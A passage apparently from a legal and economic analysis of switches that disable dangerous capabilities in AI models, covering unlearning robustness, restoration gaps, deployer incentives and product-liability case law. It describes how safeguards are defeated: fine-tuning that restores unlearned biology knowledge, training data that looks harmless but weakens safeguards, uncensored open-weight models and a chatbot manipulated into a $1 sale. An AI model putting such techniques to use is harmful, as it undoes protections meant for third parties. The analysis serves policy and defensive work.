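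This repair lowered the WMDP biology score again, even for models trained directly on some of the forgotten material. The Gauss-Newton changes transferred better than those from RMU or ELM. The repair was only partial, so the provider would still have to test the model before returning it to the customer, and check that the repair had not damaged what the customer had trained it to do.

Repeated unlearning can gradually damage a model. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) made a model forget four batches of news articles in sequence. Its method repairs the knowledge worth keeping before each small step of forgetting, and it remained stable through all four rounds, while the strongest competing method collapsed. A provider that unlearns material for years would need this kind of stability, but the paper did not test whether fine-tuning would bring the articles back.

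Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also store the unlearning in an add-on that can contain as little as 0.2% of the model's weights, which leaves the original model intact. A hosted provider could attach the add-on for one customer and leave it off for another. It would be useless as a separate file in an open-weight release, because a downloader could ignore it.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it. Hossain and colleagues therefore regard defences that work during or after fine-tuning as mainly suitable for hosted services. An open-weight model needs protection built into its weights before release.

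Hosting a model gives its provider only partial protection against harmful fine-tuning. The provider can screen the text that customers submit, but attackers have designed training sets that look harmless and still weaken a model's safeguards. The provider's stronger advantage is that it can test the fine-tuned model and refuse to run it if it fails.

### Knowledge returned through documents or search

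A capability can also return without a change to the weights. If the clinic connects its model to an online drug reference, the model can look up a dose it can no longer provide on its own.

One weakness of the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues built is that they can answer questions from a passage in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each accompanied by a biology paper summary that contained the answer. Shilov and colleagues expect Selective Gradient Masking to do no better.

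Circuit breaking did better on this test, because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. It therefore complements filtering, which resists fine-tuning better. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and also gave them the summaries, every defence failed, including the combination of filtering and circuit breaking.

They add that a model with a search tool may give an attacker little extra help, since the attacker could use the same search engine directly. This is a fair point when the answer appears in a single paragraph, but it is weaker if a stronger model can find 50 papers, notice which ones conflict and combine the rest into a plan. Multiple-choice questions do not test that ability.

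An honest deployer, such as a clinic, can deny the model access to drug references. The setting that turns off dosing advice should cover both the model's knowledge and its sources, or a clinic could turn off the knowledge and leave the drug references connected. Someone who downloads the model controls its documents and search tools, so no setting will restrict them.

### What "stays off" could mean

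A statute could build on a standard that *When Forgotten Facts Return* describes from research on image models. After both have had the same fine-tuning, an unlearned model must do no better at the forgotten task than a model retrained without the data. As a formula:

restoration gap = score of the disabled model after fine-tuning − score of a model that never had the capability, after the same fine-tuning

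Suppose the law allows a gap of up to five points between a model and the comparison model on a dosing test. After training on 1,000 letters, a filtered model scores 31% and the comparison model scores 29%, so the filtered model passes with a gap of two points. An unlearned model that scores 55% after the same training has a gap of 26 points and fails, even if it scored only 25% when the clinic bought it.

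The budget should depend on what the developer promises:

- To promise that harmless training will not restore a capability, the developer would test with the kinds of text its customers use. A test on Wikipedia articles would not be enough for a medical product.
- To promise that restoring a capability would be difficult, it would use text on the disabled subject and report the gap at several budgets, such as half a million, 13 million and 305 million tokens.
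- For an open-weight model, outside testers would also search for the most effective settings, and would combine fine-tuning with relevant documents.

The standard also needs a limit on lost usefulness, such as the 10% Hossain and colleagues allow. Otherwise a developer could pass by damaging the model so badly that it fails every test. The permitted gap must also be large enough to measure. With 157 questions and two runs, chance alone could shift the scores Deeb and Roger reported by up to about 5.5 points, so a developer could not prove a two-point gap with a test of that size.

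If a capable model can learn virology quickly from a few papers, a version never trained on the subject may become dangerous almost as fast as one that was. A small gap between the two therefore does not make a model safe. For severe risks, the statute would also need to set an absolute limit on what the model can do after fine-tuning with a stated budget.

A hosted provider can rerun the test whenever a customer fine-tunes the model, and raise the test's budget as computing gets cheaper. The developer of an open-weight model has to set a large enough budget before release.

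## Whether deployers would use the switch, and who is hurt if they do not

A switch protects nobody if the deployer leaves the dangerous capability on. The last two premises are that deployers are able and motivated to choose well, and that their choices protect the people the model could harm. Economists have studied similar questions about drivers, blasting crews and nuclear power plants for decades.

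### The cheapest way to prevent an accident

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi is closely associated with the idea of the least-cost avoider, the person or company that could prevent a harm most cheaply. Making that party liable should prevent accidents at the lowest cost. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) proposed that courts ask which party was best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. For an AI model, that party may not be a single company, because the developer usually knows more about what the model might do, while the deployer knows what it needs the model for and can use the switch.

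Precautions also cost money, so the aim is to minimize the cost of care plus the expected harm, as Shavell (2002) explains in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*. In one of his examples, an accident would cause a loss of 100. Its probability is 15% without care, 10% with moderate care costing 3, and 8% with high care costing 6. The totals are 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is best. Someone who pays for all the harm will choose moderate care, but someone who never pays for accidents will take no care, because even moderate care would cost them 3 and save them nothing.

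A developer with full immunity pays at most a refund after an accident. The case for immunity therefore depends on deployers taking precautions in the developer's place, at a reasonable cost.

### A worked example

Suppose each deployer of a model has a 1% chance per year of an accident that costs $1 million, so the expected harm is $10,000. Disabling the risky capability would cost the deployer $2,000 in setup and lost convenience, and would cut the expected harm to $2,000. The developer could instead fix the model for $4,000 per deployer, which would cut the expected harm to $1,000.

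| Precaution | Cost of the precaution | Remaining expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| The deployer uses the switch | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| The developer fixes the model | $4,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |

The deployer is the least-cost avoider here, by $1,000. But the fix protects people at every deployer, while the switch helps only where somebody uses it. If u is the share of deployers that use it, the average total is:

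average total = 4,000u + 10,000(1 − u) = 10,000 − 6,000u

This average is less than $5,000 only if more than five-sixths of deployers, or about 83%, use the switch. If half use it, the average is $7,000, which is $2,000 more than the fix would have cost.

A deployer deciding whether to use the switch will compare the $2,000 cost with its own savings. The switch prevents $8,000 of expected harm, so a deployer gains only if it would bear more than a quarter of that harm. A hospital that expects to pay for half of its patients' injuries would save $4,000 and use the switch. A marketing firm that expects to pay for a tenth of the harm it causes would save $800 and leave the capability on.

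The number of deployers also matters, because a developer can often make one fix for all of them. A $4 million fix costs $4,000 per deployer if it serves 1,000 deployers, but only $400 if it serves 10,000. The lower figure would bring the total per deployer down to $1,400, far below the $4,000 total for the switch. Relying on deployers therefore makes least sense for the most widely used models, unless deployers' needs differ too much for a single fix. For example, a developer that removed dosing advice for every clinic would also take it away from hospital pharmacists who want it.

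### When both sides can take care

Shavell distinguishes accidents that only one side can prevent, such as an airplane crashing into a building, from those that depend on care by both sides. His two sides are the injurer and the victim, but a developer and a deployer can also both influence an accident. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies his work to AI and warns that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party without liability will tend to invest too little in preventing it.

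Splitting the liability equally can leave developers and deployers each waiting for the other to act. In the worked example, a developer that bore half the harm would save $4,500 by making the $4,000 fix. But it would save more if deployers used the switch, because it would spend nothing and bear only $1,000 of the remaining harm. A deployer would likewise prefer the developer to act.

Deployers buy models from developers, so the price of the model can pass some of the cost between them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a theoretical market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Only the firms bear the cost of accidents. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because its fees do not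 capture all the benefits of its safety work. The results are similar if the provider is liable.

That last result suggests that a safe harbor might change little between a developer and a deployer that can negotiate. But Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes, and the only accident losses it counts are the firms' own penalties and reputational damage, so harm to a stranger affects their decisions only if it leads to one of these.

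Rules aimed only at deployers could backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses a simple market in which a specialist adapts a general-purpose developer's model. A weak minimum safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than having no standard. Tsoy's model, which includes competition and bargaining over fees, does not produce this effect. A duty on deployers to use the switch might work as intended, but a legislature should not assume that the developer's safety efforts would stay the same.

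### Deployers who cannot pay

A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full compensation it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could owe $100,000. This person will treat the liability as $30,000, because that is the most they can lose.

Suppose the law makes a small clinic liable for the whole $1 million accident in the worked example, but the clinic has only $200,000. It would bear only a fifth of the harm, so it leaves the capability on. Full liability gives a deployer enough reason to use the switch only if it has at least $250,000 to lose, a quarter of the harm.

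Some injurers never face a claim, which Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call the disappearing defendant problem in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. This could be common with AI, since a patient may never learn that a model suggested the dose. If only half of injured patients sued, a deployer would have enough reason to use the switch only if it had at least $500,000 to lose.

Negligence liability gives poorer defendants a somewhat stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because defendants who take reasonable care owe nothing. If courts accepted use of the switch as reasonable care, a deployer could escape liability entirely by spending $2,000 to use it. Doing so would be worthwhile for any deployer with more than $200,000 to lose, whereas the threshold under strict liability is $250,000.

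Pommey (2026) shows that how a regulator divides penalties among the parties responsible for an accident matters if some of them cannot pay, which is an exception to a standard result in economics. When one party hires another to prevent accidents, the regulator should sometimes penalise only the hiring party. A developer that leaves prevention to its customers is in a roughly similar position to the hiring party, which is a reason to keep it liable when those customers have little money.

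Jurors may also put too much of the blame on people who cannot pay. In experiments described in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), about a third of mock jurors blamed the AI system itself in at least one scenario. An AI system has no money, and some of the blame placed on it shifted to the victim or the system's user, an estimated 73% by one measure and 27% by another. Users usually have less money than the company that deployed the system, so the victim might collect less.

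The paper proposes joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect full compensation from any responsible defendant. If a clinic went bankrupt, a developer that shared responsibility would also have to pay the clinic's share. This is nearly the opposite of a safe harbor, and the paper acknowledges that it could burden small AI companies.

### Do deployers change the settings?

Nobody appears to have measured how many deployers disable capabilities they don't need. People often keep the default. Employees, for example, are much more likely to join a pension plan if their employer enrols them automatically. A bank with a compliance department would probably review its settings more carefully, but 83% is a high threshold for deployers as a whole.

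Some public failures involved companies that had done little to restrict their models. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes a Chevrolet dealership that put a ChatGPT-based chatbot on its website with minimal customisation. In December 2023, users got it to agree to sell a vehicle worth about $70,000 for $1, and the dealership disabled it only after the incident attracted attention. In another case, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his trip, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. A deployer that expects such rulings has some reason to check what its chatbot can do, but these cases involved small sums and do not show how most deployers behave.

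The switch's default setting could matter more than deployers' diligence. If the risky capability is off by default and only 10% of deployers turn it on, it stays off for the other 90%, which is above the 83% threshold. The 10% will also have made a deliberate choice, which is a better reason to hold them responsible than failing to notice a setting. A safe harbor could therefore require dangerous capabilities to be off by default.

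The evidence is better on people who remove restrictions from open-weight models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with safety training deliberately removed, and 8,164 compressed copies, that appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. The copies remain available even if the original maker deletes its model. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications built on or recommending such models, and classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

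These figures count entries on websites, and 10a Labs searched for models without safeguards, so they do not measure the share of deployers who remove safeguards. They also concern models trained to refuse requests, not models that never learned a subject. But they show that many people want more capability than the developer intended to allow.

Convenience also seems to have a large effect. After a new tool let people remove safeguards with a single command, the number of new models rose from about 89 a month to 338. One family of models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because a popular service for running models offers it by default. Honest deployers, too, would probably be much more likely to use a one-click switch than one that requires another round of training.

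### The case for making deployers responsible

Deployers know what they are using the model for. In securities law, argues the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a brokerage that uses a general-purpose model has a compliance team and knows which rules apply to its business, while the developer would have to guard against every possible violation by every customer. Cato adds that even an individual can usually get legal advice about one planned transaction for less than the developer would spend. Similarly, a clinic knows whether it wants dosing advice, but the developer may not know whether its customer is a clinic or a pharmacology teacher.

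Ramakrishnan thinks it would be wrong to hold a developer automatically liable if its model taught programming so well that a beginner used the lessons to steal cryptocurrency, or if a university carelessly fine-tuned the model to diagnose rare diseases. Holding developers liable for everything could also make models less useful. A developer might, for example, make its model refuse reasonable questions about medicine doses. With a switch and some protection from liability, it could offer dosing advice to the customers who want it.

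If deployers pay for accidents, they have a reason to demand reliable switches and clear test results, and to change providers if they don't get them. This pressure could lead developers to provide both without a lawsuit. It should work best for large customers that can compare several models and would bear most of the harm themselves, and less well for a customer like a small clinic, which has little influence over a major AI company.

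Shifting liability would also help small developers and those that release open-weight models. Cato quotes the economist Tyler Cowen as saying that full liability for every kind of output would probably bankrupt AI providers. Ramakrishnan says that open release can support independent safety research and reduce the power of a few large companies. A university laboratory could not offer these benefits if one claim might close it. But a refund-only rule would also protect the largest companies, unless the legislature limited it to smaller ones.

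*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes narrower protection that covers only tort claims over harm from users' misuse. It also considers replacing immunity with a presumption of reasonable care, or ending the protection entirely, above a certain threshold. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence law already lets courts dismiss weak claims early, but he calls it indefensible to say developers should owe nothing for foreseeable misuse.

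### People who have no switch

Markets and contracts give little protection to people who take no part in them. A clinic can compare models and negotiate a discount, but its patients may not know that it uses AI. If the developer is immune and the clinic cannot pay, an injured patient bears the loss.

Deployer-loss immunity protects the developer from claims by its customers but not from claims by outsiders. This is roughly the reverse of Musser's plan, which would let only customers and people close to them sue over economic losses. Musser's concern about ruinous claims is reasonable, but for physical injuries deployer-loss immunity is fairer because customers, unlike outsiders, can protect themselves by contract.

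Misuse is an even harder problem for the safe harbor. Someone who downloads a model to start an epidemic will not disable its virology module, and the threat of having to pay compensation will hardly deter a person prepared to commit mass murder. The easiest reliable precaution is therefore for the developer to delete the module before release.

Liability is only a partial solution even if it stays with the developer. Ramakrishnan describes a company worth $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. Spending another $40 million on safety would cut the risk of that harm from 1% to 0.5%. This would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, but under strict liability it would save the company only $25 million, because the company cannot lose more than it has. He therefore argues for negligence liability, under which the extra spending would also improve the company's chances of owing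 nothing. Full immunity would remove the incentive under either rule. He also wants the government or independent experts to check that developers investigate and reduce their models' risks, because fear of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to look for risks.

The developer also knows the model best and can test it far more thoroughly than a clinic. A Lawfare article explains that product liability is meant to make producers test their products and add precautions before selling them. Immunity might make a developer less afraid that its test results will be used against it in court, but it would remove much of the reason to run the tests.

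The law professor Gabriel Weil, whose work Ramakrishnan discusses, favors strict liability for dangerous AI. Weil argues that models may cause harm through behavior that current science cannot predict or prevent, and that negligence claims would then fail because the developer had no reasonable precaution to take. Ramakrishnan disagrees, since a jury could decide that releasing such a model was itself careless. Their dispute is about how developers should be liable, but unforeseeable harm also weakens the case for a safe harbor, because no one can build a switch for a danger that no one has foreseen.

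The arguments for holding deployers responsible are strongest for a company like Cato's brokerage, which understands how it uses the model and can pay for any harm that results. They do not justify giving the developer immunity for harm to strangers when the deployer has little money or wants to cause the harm.

### Would insurers cover the deployer?

Insurance could compensate the patient and give the clinic a reason to use the switch. In the worked example, an insurer whose premiums covered only the expected cost of claims would charge $10,000 a year with the capability on and $2,000 with it off. An insured deployer would readily spend $2,000 on disabling the capability to save $8,000 in premiums.

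The discount works only if the insurer can check the setting. Shavell explains that insurers tend to reward precautions they can verify cheaply, such as safety devices. If they cannot check, insurance can make customers less careful. The provider of a hosted model could record when the switch was on and share the record with the insurer. With an open-weight model, the insurer would have to trust the deployer or inspect its computers. It would also have to repeat the tests whenever the deployer fine-tuned the model.

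Deployers with the least money have the least reason to buy liability insurance. If Shavell's defendant with $30,000 bought $100,000 of insurance, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses they would never have had to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that the law must require such companies to insure themselves. It cites research on environmental harm showing that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. Shavell (2005) also studies the alternative of allowing only people with enough assets to take part in a risky activity.

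A safe harbor could make the developer's immunity depend on the deployer having enough insurance to compensate third parties who are harmed. The developer would then have a reason to check each deployer's coverage before unlocking a risky capability. This could work for hosted models, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot check the insurance of anonymous downloaders.

Insurers might find deployers easier to cover than developers. A clinic's letter writing is a single, familiar use, while Ramakrishnan notes that a general-purpose developer's risk is hard to insure because the range of possible misuse is so vast. However, claims are hard to predict because of the shortage of precedents that Eastland described. One flaw in a popular model could also injure patients at hundreds of clinics in the same month. An insurer would probably respond by limiting its total payments or excluding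 such events. The clinic would also have to check that its existing malpractice policy covered advice from AI.

Developers could take on some of the risk themselves. Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that cloud computing companies already promise to cover certain losses for low-risk customers. For catastrophes, he suggests a collective scheme like the one for the US nuclear industry. Ordinary liability insurance will not help the downloader's victims, because insurers do not knowingly cover deliberate harm.

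Haykel discusses no-fault compensation, which pays victims quickly without requiring them to prove who was responsible. A no-fault fund could pay people whom a safe harbor left without a claim. To also encourage precautions, it would have to charge higher contributions for models and deployments with dangerous capabilities left on.

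## How courts treat optional safety features and later changes to a product

For more than fifty years, American courts have been deciding when a manufacturer may leave a safety choice to its customer. The cases concern products such as punch presses, buses and meat grinders, and no court appears to have applied them to a disabled AI capability. They are still the best guide to the duties a developer would have today if it sold a model with capabilities that users could disable. They would remain relevant if courts preferred negligence to product liability, as Ramakrishnan proposes, because several of them address both.

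### Leaving the choice to the buyer

In 1966 John Bexiga, an 18-year-old high school student, was working nights at a New Jersey factory. His foreman put him on a ten-ton punch press he had never used. He placed metal discs on it by hand, about one every ten seconds, and pressed a foot pedal to bring down the ram. After 40 minutes he reached in to straighten a disc just as his foot went to the pedal, and the ram crushed his hand.

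In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp* (1972), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a manufacturer who can feasibly install a necessary safety device may not leave the job to the "haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser". Havir had made a press with nothing to protect its operator. It followed the custom of the trade, which left safety devices to the buyer, and a state law also required factory owners to fit them. But an engineer testified that buyers "almost never" did. The court overturned the dismissal of the case and ordered a new trial. A jury could find the press defective unless a safety device would have made it unusable for its intended purposes.

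The court said Havir could not reasonably supply every guardrail and gate, because these had to change with the job. But two widely spaced buttons, which the operator had to press with both hands, suited every normal job, and no evidence showed that an owner could not switch them off for an unusual one.

For an AI model, the closest equivalent to the two buttons is a dangerous capability that is off by default. The clinic does not need dosing advice to write its letters, and a hospital pharmacy that wants it can turn it on. A developer that ships the model with dosing advice on and leaves each clinic to turn it off is in much the same position as Havir. Evidence that deployers rarely change the setting would help the injured patient, just as the engineer's testimony helped Bexiga.

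New York's courts are more willing to respect the buyer's decision. In 1988 a reversing school bus hit Concetta Scarangella, a bus driver, in her employer's parking yard. The bus maker had offered an alarm that sounded when the bus was in reverse. The employer's president, who had been at the company for more than 30 years, knew about the alarm but declined it because "it screams" and neighbors were already complaining about noise. He told his drivers to use the horn instead. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, ruled for the bus maker.

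In *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.*, the same court restated its three conditions for such a ruling. If all three hold, the product is not defective merely because it lacked an optional safety feature. The last two columns apply the conditions to the clinic that never noticed its dosing switch and to a hospital whose pharmacists chose to leave dosing advice on.

| Condition | Clinic | Hospital |
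|---|---|---|
| The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and actually knows that the safety feature is available | No | Probably |
| In some normal uses, the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature | Perhaps, if staff only write letters | Yes, if a pharmacist checks every dose |
| The buyer can weigh the benefits and risks of doing without the feature for its own planned use | Doubtful | Yes |

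The clinic fails the first condition even if the developer described the switch on its settings page, because the buyer must actually know about the switch. In a 2021 appeal ruling published by the New York Courts, an employer testified that he "didn't know" a backup alarm was available for his truck, and the judges held that his testimony put the first condition in dispute. According to Mausler's *New York Court Weakens Product Liability Defenses*, the exception may also have become harder to use after a 2009 ruling about loading dock equipment.

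Scarangella had not chosen the bus or declined the alarm, yet her employer's decision to decline it defeated her claim against the manufacturer. Her case is a problem for the view that a deployer's choice should bind only the deployer. The court drew on an earlier case in which a lower court had dismissed a claim over missing crash bars, but the injured person in that case was an experienced motorcyclist who had removed such bars from a previous motorcycle. A hospital's patient is more like Scarangella than the motorcyclist, because the hospital makes the choice.

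In *Fasolas*, the New York Court of Appeals held that a manufacturer can rely on the *Scarangella* exception when the buyer is a rental company rather than the user, provided the three conditions hold. The court reasoned that a rental company may know its customers and control what they rent. Elias Fasolas had rented a small loader for two days, and a tree slid into its open cab and killed him. The rental company had bought the loader without an optional door kit that cost $800 to $1,000. A jury awarded $1 million and put half the fault on the rental company and half on the two Bobcat companies that made and distributed the loader. The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial of the claim against the Bobcat companies.

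Judge Jenny Rivera dissented, arguing that the renter was the one who needed the information and never received it. Her objection would apply equally if a developer explained its switch to a software vendor, which then sold the product to a clinic without mentioning the switch. Under the majority's approach, the vendor's knowledge might be enough to protect the developer.

The analogy with optional equipment is weakest on whether buyers know what they are getting. A bus company can hear that a bus has no alarm, but a clinic may not realise that its letter-writing tool gives dosing advice. The analogy also fails for someone who downloads an open-weight model to start an epidemic, because the third condition depends on the buyer weighing safety against other benefits, and this person wants the model to be dangerous.

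### When the customer changes the product

A different rule applies if the product was safe when sold and the customer made it dangerous. In 1971, a molding machine at a plastics factory crushed the hand of Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old who had worked there for about three weeks. The machine would not run while its safety gate was open, but the closed gate blocked the continuous nylon cord on which his employer made beads. The employer had therefore cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window, and Robinson's hand went through it.

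The manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, knew about the holes. Its staff had seen the same ones in other machines at the factory, and it had written to complain about them but refused to change its design. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), the New York Court of Appeals still dismissed the claim. It held that a manufacturer is not responsible for a substantial modification that destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". A dissenting judge pointed out that $200 two-handed controls would have made the $28,000 machine safe for making beads.

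If a hospital restores dosing advice by training a filtered model on its own dosing tables, the developer could argue that the hospital, like Robinson's employer, made a safe product dangerous. The developer would have a good chance of defeating a claim about the model's design, even if it had known what the hospital planned.

Two later rulings limit this defence in ways that matter for AI models. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986), the same court let a claim go ahead over a forklift with a removable overhead guard. Evidence suggested that the manufacturer had deliberately built the forklift to work without the guard, so removing it was different from cutting a hole in a gate.

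A developer that provides a switch has also built its model to work with the capability on. If a deployer turns the capability off and later back on, the developer would struggle to call this a substantial modification. The developer could therefore lose a defence by providing the switch that qualifies it for the proposed safe harbor, when it would have had that defence if it had removed the capability permanently. It would have to rely on the *Scarangella* conditions instead. The same could be true of a provider that sells fine-tuning as a service, since it has designed its model for customers to change.

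The other limit concerns safety features that fail in ordinary use. In 2004 a post hole digger caught the jacket of Jessica Bowers, who was 16, and severed her arm. The farmer who owned it had removed its plastic safety shield after years of digging had broken it. A new shield cost $40 and took at most half an hour to fit, but he expected it to break too. The shield sometimes touched the ground during the manufacturer's trials, but nobody had tested how much ground contact it could withstand.

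A jury awarded Bowers about $8.8 million and put 30% of the blame on the farmer and 67% on the companies that made, distributed and sold the machine. The New York Court of Appeals upheld the verdict in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014). A manufacturer can still be liable after a user removes a broken shield if the shield was badly designed. A dissenting judge thought the farmer's conduct was exactly what the rule in *Robinson* covered.

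The clinic that fine-tunes its model on old letters is much closer to the farmer than to Robinson's employer, because it does not intend to restore dosing advice. If the developer used unlearning to disable that capability and harmless training brings it back, a court could treat the switch like a shield that wore out too soon. The developer's test records would then be important evidence, because a developer that had never tested the switch against ordinary fine-tuning would be much like a manufacturer that had never tested its shield against the ground.

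The court added that manufacturers need not make parts that never wear out, and that the case might have gone differently if the shield had been well designed but due for replacement. A developer could rely on this by stating how much fine-tuning its switch can withstand and when the customer must test it again. A clinic that ignored a clear instruction like this would bear more of the blame. The comparison is imperfect because the farmer could see that his shield was broken, while the clinic could find the problem only by testing.

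The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, has proposed a model state bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, that would settle many of these questions. Under the bill, a developer would stop being the manufacturer if someone else substantially altered the model and the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count as a substantial alteration, and neither would any change the developer should have known that releasing the model would make possible. The developer would have to prove that the exception applied.

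This reverses *Robinson*, where the manufacturer's foresight made no difference. It would be especially hard on developers of open-weight models, who can foresee that strangers will retrain their models. Under the bill, offering a control that is impractical to use would also not rule out a finding that the model was defective.

### The duty to warn

A developer that defeats a design-defect claim can still be liable for failing to warn. In 1993, a meat grinder caught the hand of Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old recent immigrant to the United States who had worked at a New York supermarket for a week. Hobart had sold the grinder with a guard, but somebody removed it while the supermarket owned the machine. The grinder had no label with a warning to use it only with the guard.

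In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals held that a failure-to-warn claim can survive even when a substantial modification defeats the design claim. A federal appeals court then upheld the verdict against Hobart in *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1999), in an opinion by Judge Guido Calabresi, the scholar of accident costs.

Hobart argued that everyone knows meat grinders are dangerous. Calabresi replied that a warning can also tell people about a safer alternative. A "steep grade" sign adds little on a visibly steep road, but a sign pointing to a flatter road is useful to every driver. Similarly, a worker who knows that a grinder can injure him may not know that a guard exists and that he can ask for it.

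The nurse in the clinic could use similar information. She probably knows that AI makes mistakes, so she would learn nothing new from a general notice saying so. A message beside the answer could explain that the clinic can turn off dosing advice and should do so unless a pharmacist checks each dose. New York courts judge the need for a warning by what the injured worker knew, even if the employer knew more. So a notice to the clinic's manager might not be enough, although the injured person here is a patient, who would see neither the notice nor the message.

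The duty to warn can continue after the sale. In *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016), the law firm Wilson Elser describes a 1984 New York ruling that made the duty depend on the degree of danger, the number of reported accidents, the cost of a warning and the maker's ability to track its product. If a developer that hosts its model learned that fine-tuning on ordinary letters restores dosing advice, it could email every affected customer within minutes. The developer of an open-weight model could at least post a notice where people download it.

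A manufacturer usually bears less of the blame for failing to warn than for a bad design, and sometimes bears none. The jury in Liriano's case assigned 5% of the liability to Hobart and 95% to the supermarket, and a second jury found Liriano one-third at fault for his injury. In a more recent meat grinder case, the same federal court upheld the dismissal of every claim, according to Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case*. Nothing suggested that the manufacturer had meant anyone to use the grinder without its guard, or that the lack of a warning had caused the injury.

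### Components and expert buyers

Many deployers buy a product that a vendor has built on another company's model, so the model's developer may describe the model as a component. Under the component-parts rule in US law, the supplier of a sound component is generally not liable for a finished product that someone else designed badly. For example, a company that makes sound bolts would generally not be liable if a crane collapsed because its designer used too few of them. The supplier is liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product and the integration made the product defective.

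The rule would help a developer if the model gave a correct dose and the vendor's software then printed it in the wrong patient's letter. It would not help much in the clinic's case, where the model itself recommended twice the safe dose. The developer could also lose its protection by helping the vendor set up the dosing feature. The comparison with a bolt is also weak, because a bolt does one job that its buyer understands, while a general-purpose model has many abilities that the vendor never wanted.

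A manufacturer may have to warn users even when its own product is not defective. In *Matter of New York City Asbestos Litig* (2016), the New York Court of Appeals held that a manufacturer must warn about the known dangers of using its product with another company's product if its own product cannot work as intended without the other one. Under this ruling, a developer whose medical model needs an outside drug database would have to warn about the known dangers of using the two together. The ruling probably would not apply if a clinic connected a database that the model did not need.

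Under the sophisticated-purchaser rule, a supplier can often satisfy its duty to warn by selling to an expert buyer that already understands the danger, as long as it is reasonable to rely on that buyer to inform the people at risk. A developer could more reasonably rely on a hospital with a pharmacy department than on a small clinic with one part-time computer technician. Reliance stops being reasonable once the supplier knows that the buyer ignores safety. The dissenting judge in *Robinson* argued that Reed-Prentice could not expect warnings from an employer that had cut the same hole in three earlier machines.

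The rule suits a deployer that restores a capability deliberately, but not one that does so by accident. A hospital that trains a model on dosing tables knows what it is adding, but even a medical expert may not know that training on letters can undo unlearning, which the developer is far more likely to know.

### Modifiers in European law

Developers have less protection under the European Union's Product Liability Directive. If a model is defective, the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to an injured person because a third party's conduct contributed to the injury. The clinic's failure to use the switch would not reduce what the developer owes the patient. A European court could still consider the switch and its instructions when deciding whether the model was defective.

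A company that modifies a product becomes its manufacturer if the modification is substantial, takes place outside the original manufacturer's control, and the company then supplies the product or puts it into service. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, a substantial modification is one that:

- changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee; and
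- creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

A vendor that adds dosing advice to a letter-writing model and sells the result to clinics would probably meet this test, and a hospital that does the same for its own staff might too. Foresight has the opposite effect here from the one it had in *Robinson*. If the developer's risk assessment covered fine-tuning on medical letters and the return of dosing advice, the change would not be substantial, and the developer would remain the only manufacturer.

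A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This rule is easy to apply to a tractor with new brakes but harder to apply to a model, because ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight. A vendor that puts its changes in a separate add-on could more easily show what it altered.

Disabling a capability could also be a substantial modification. A clinic that uses the developer's own switch makes a change the developer foresaw. A vendor that runs its own unlearning on an open-weight model to remove a hazard is in a riskier position, because unlearning often damages related knowledge. If the model no longer recognised dangerous drug combinations, the vendor would have created a new hazard.

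The Kamp-Geer rule would make this problem more common, because customers could disable parts whose removal nobody has assessed. Developers could also remain responsible for the effects of their customers' changes to the model. The Directive treats a manufacturer as controlling any modification it authorises, and a licence to disable anything might count as authorisation.

The EU's 2024 AI Act has separate rules for those who modify AI systems. These rules assign the Act's safety duties but do not themselves provide compensation. A deployer takes over the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it substantially modifies the system, puts its own name on it, or changes another system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A hospital that turns a letter writer into a dosing adviser could meet the last condition, since software that recommends treatment is often a regulated medical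 device. A clinic has not changed the system's purpose if dosing advice accidentally reappears in its letters.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally counts as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Restoring a disabled capability takes far less, so someone could restore a dangerous one without taking on a provider's duties for the model.

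### How much protection developers already have

The table shows the likely results when a patient sues the developer. The American column is based on the New York cases, and courts in other states may decide differently.

| What happened | New York | European Union |
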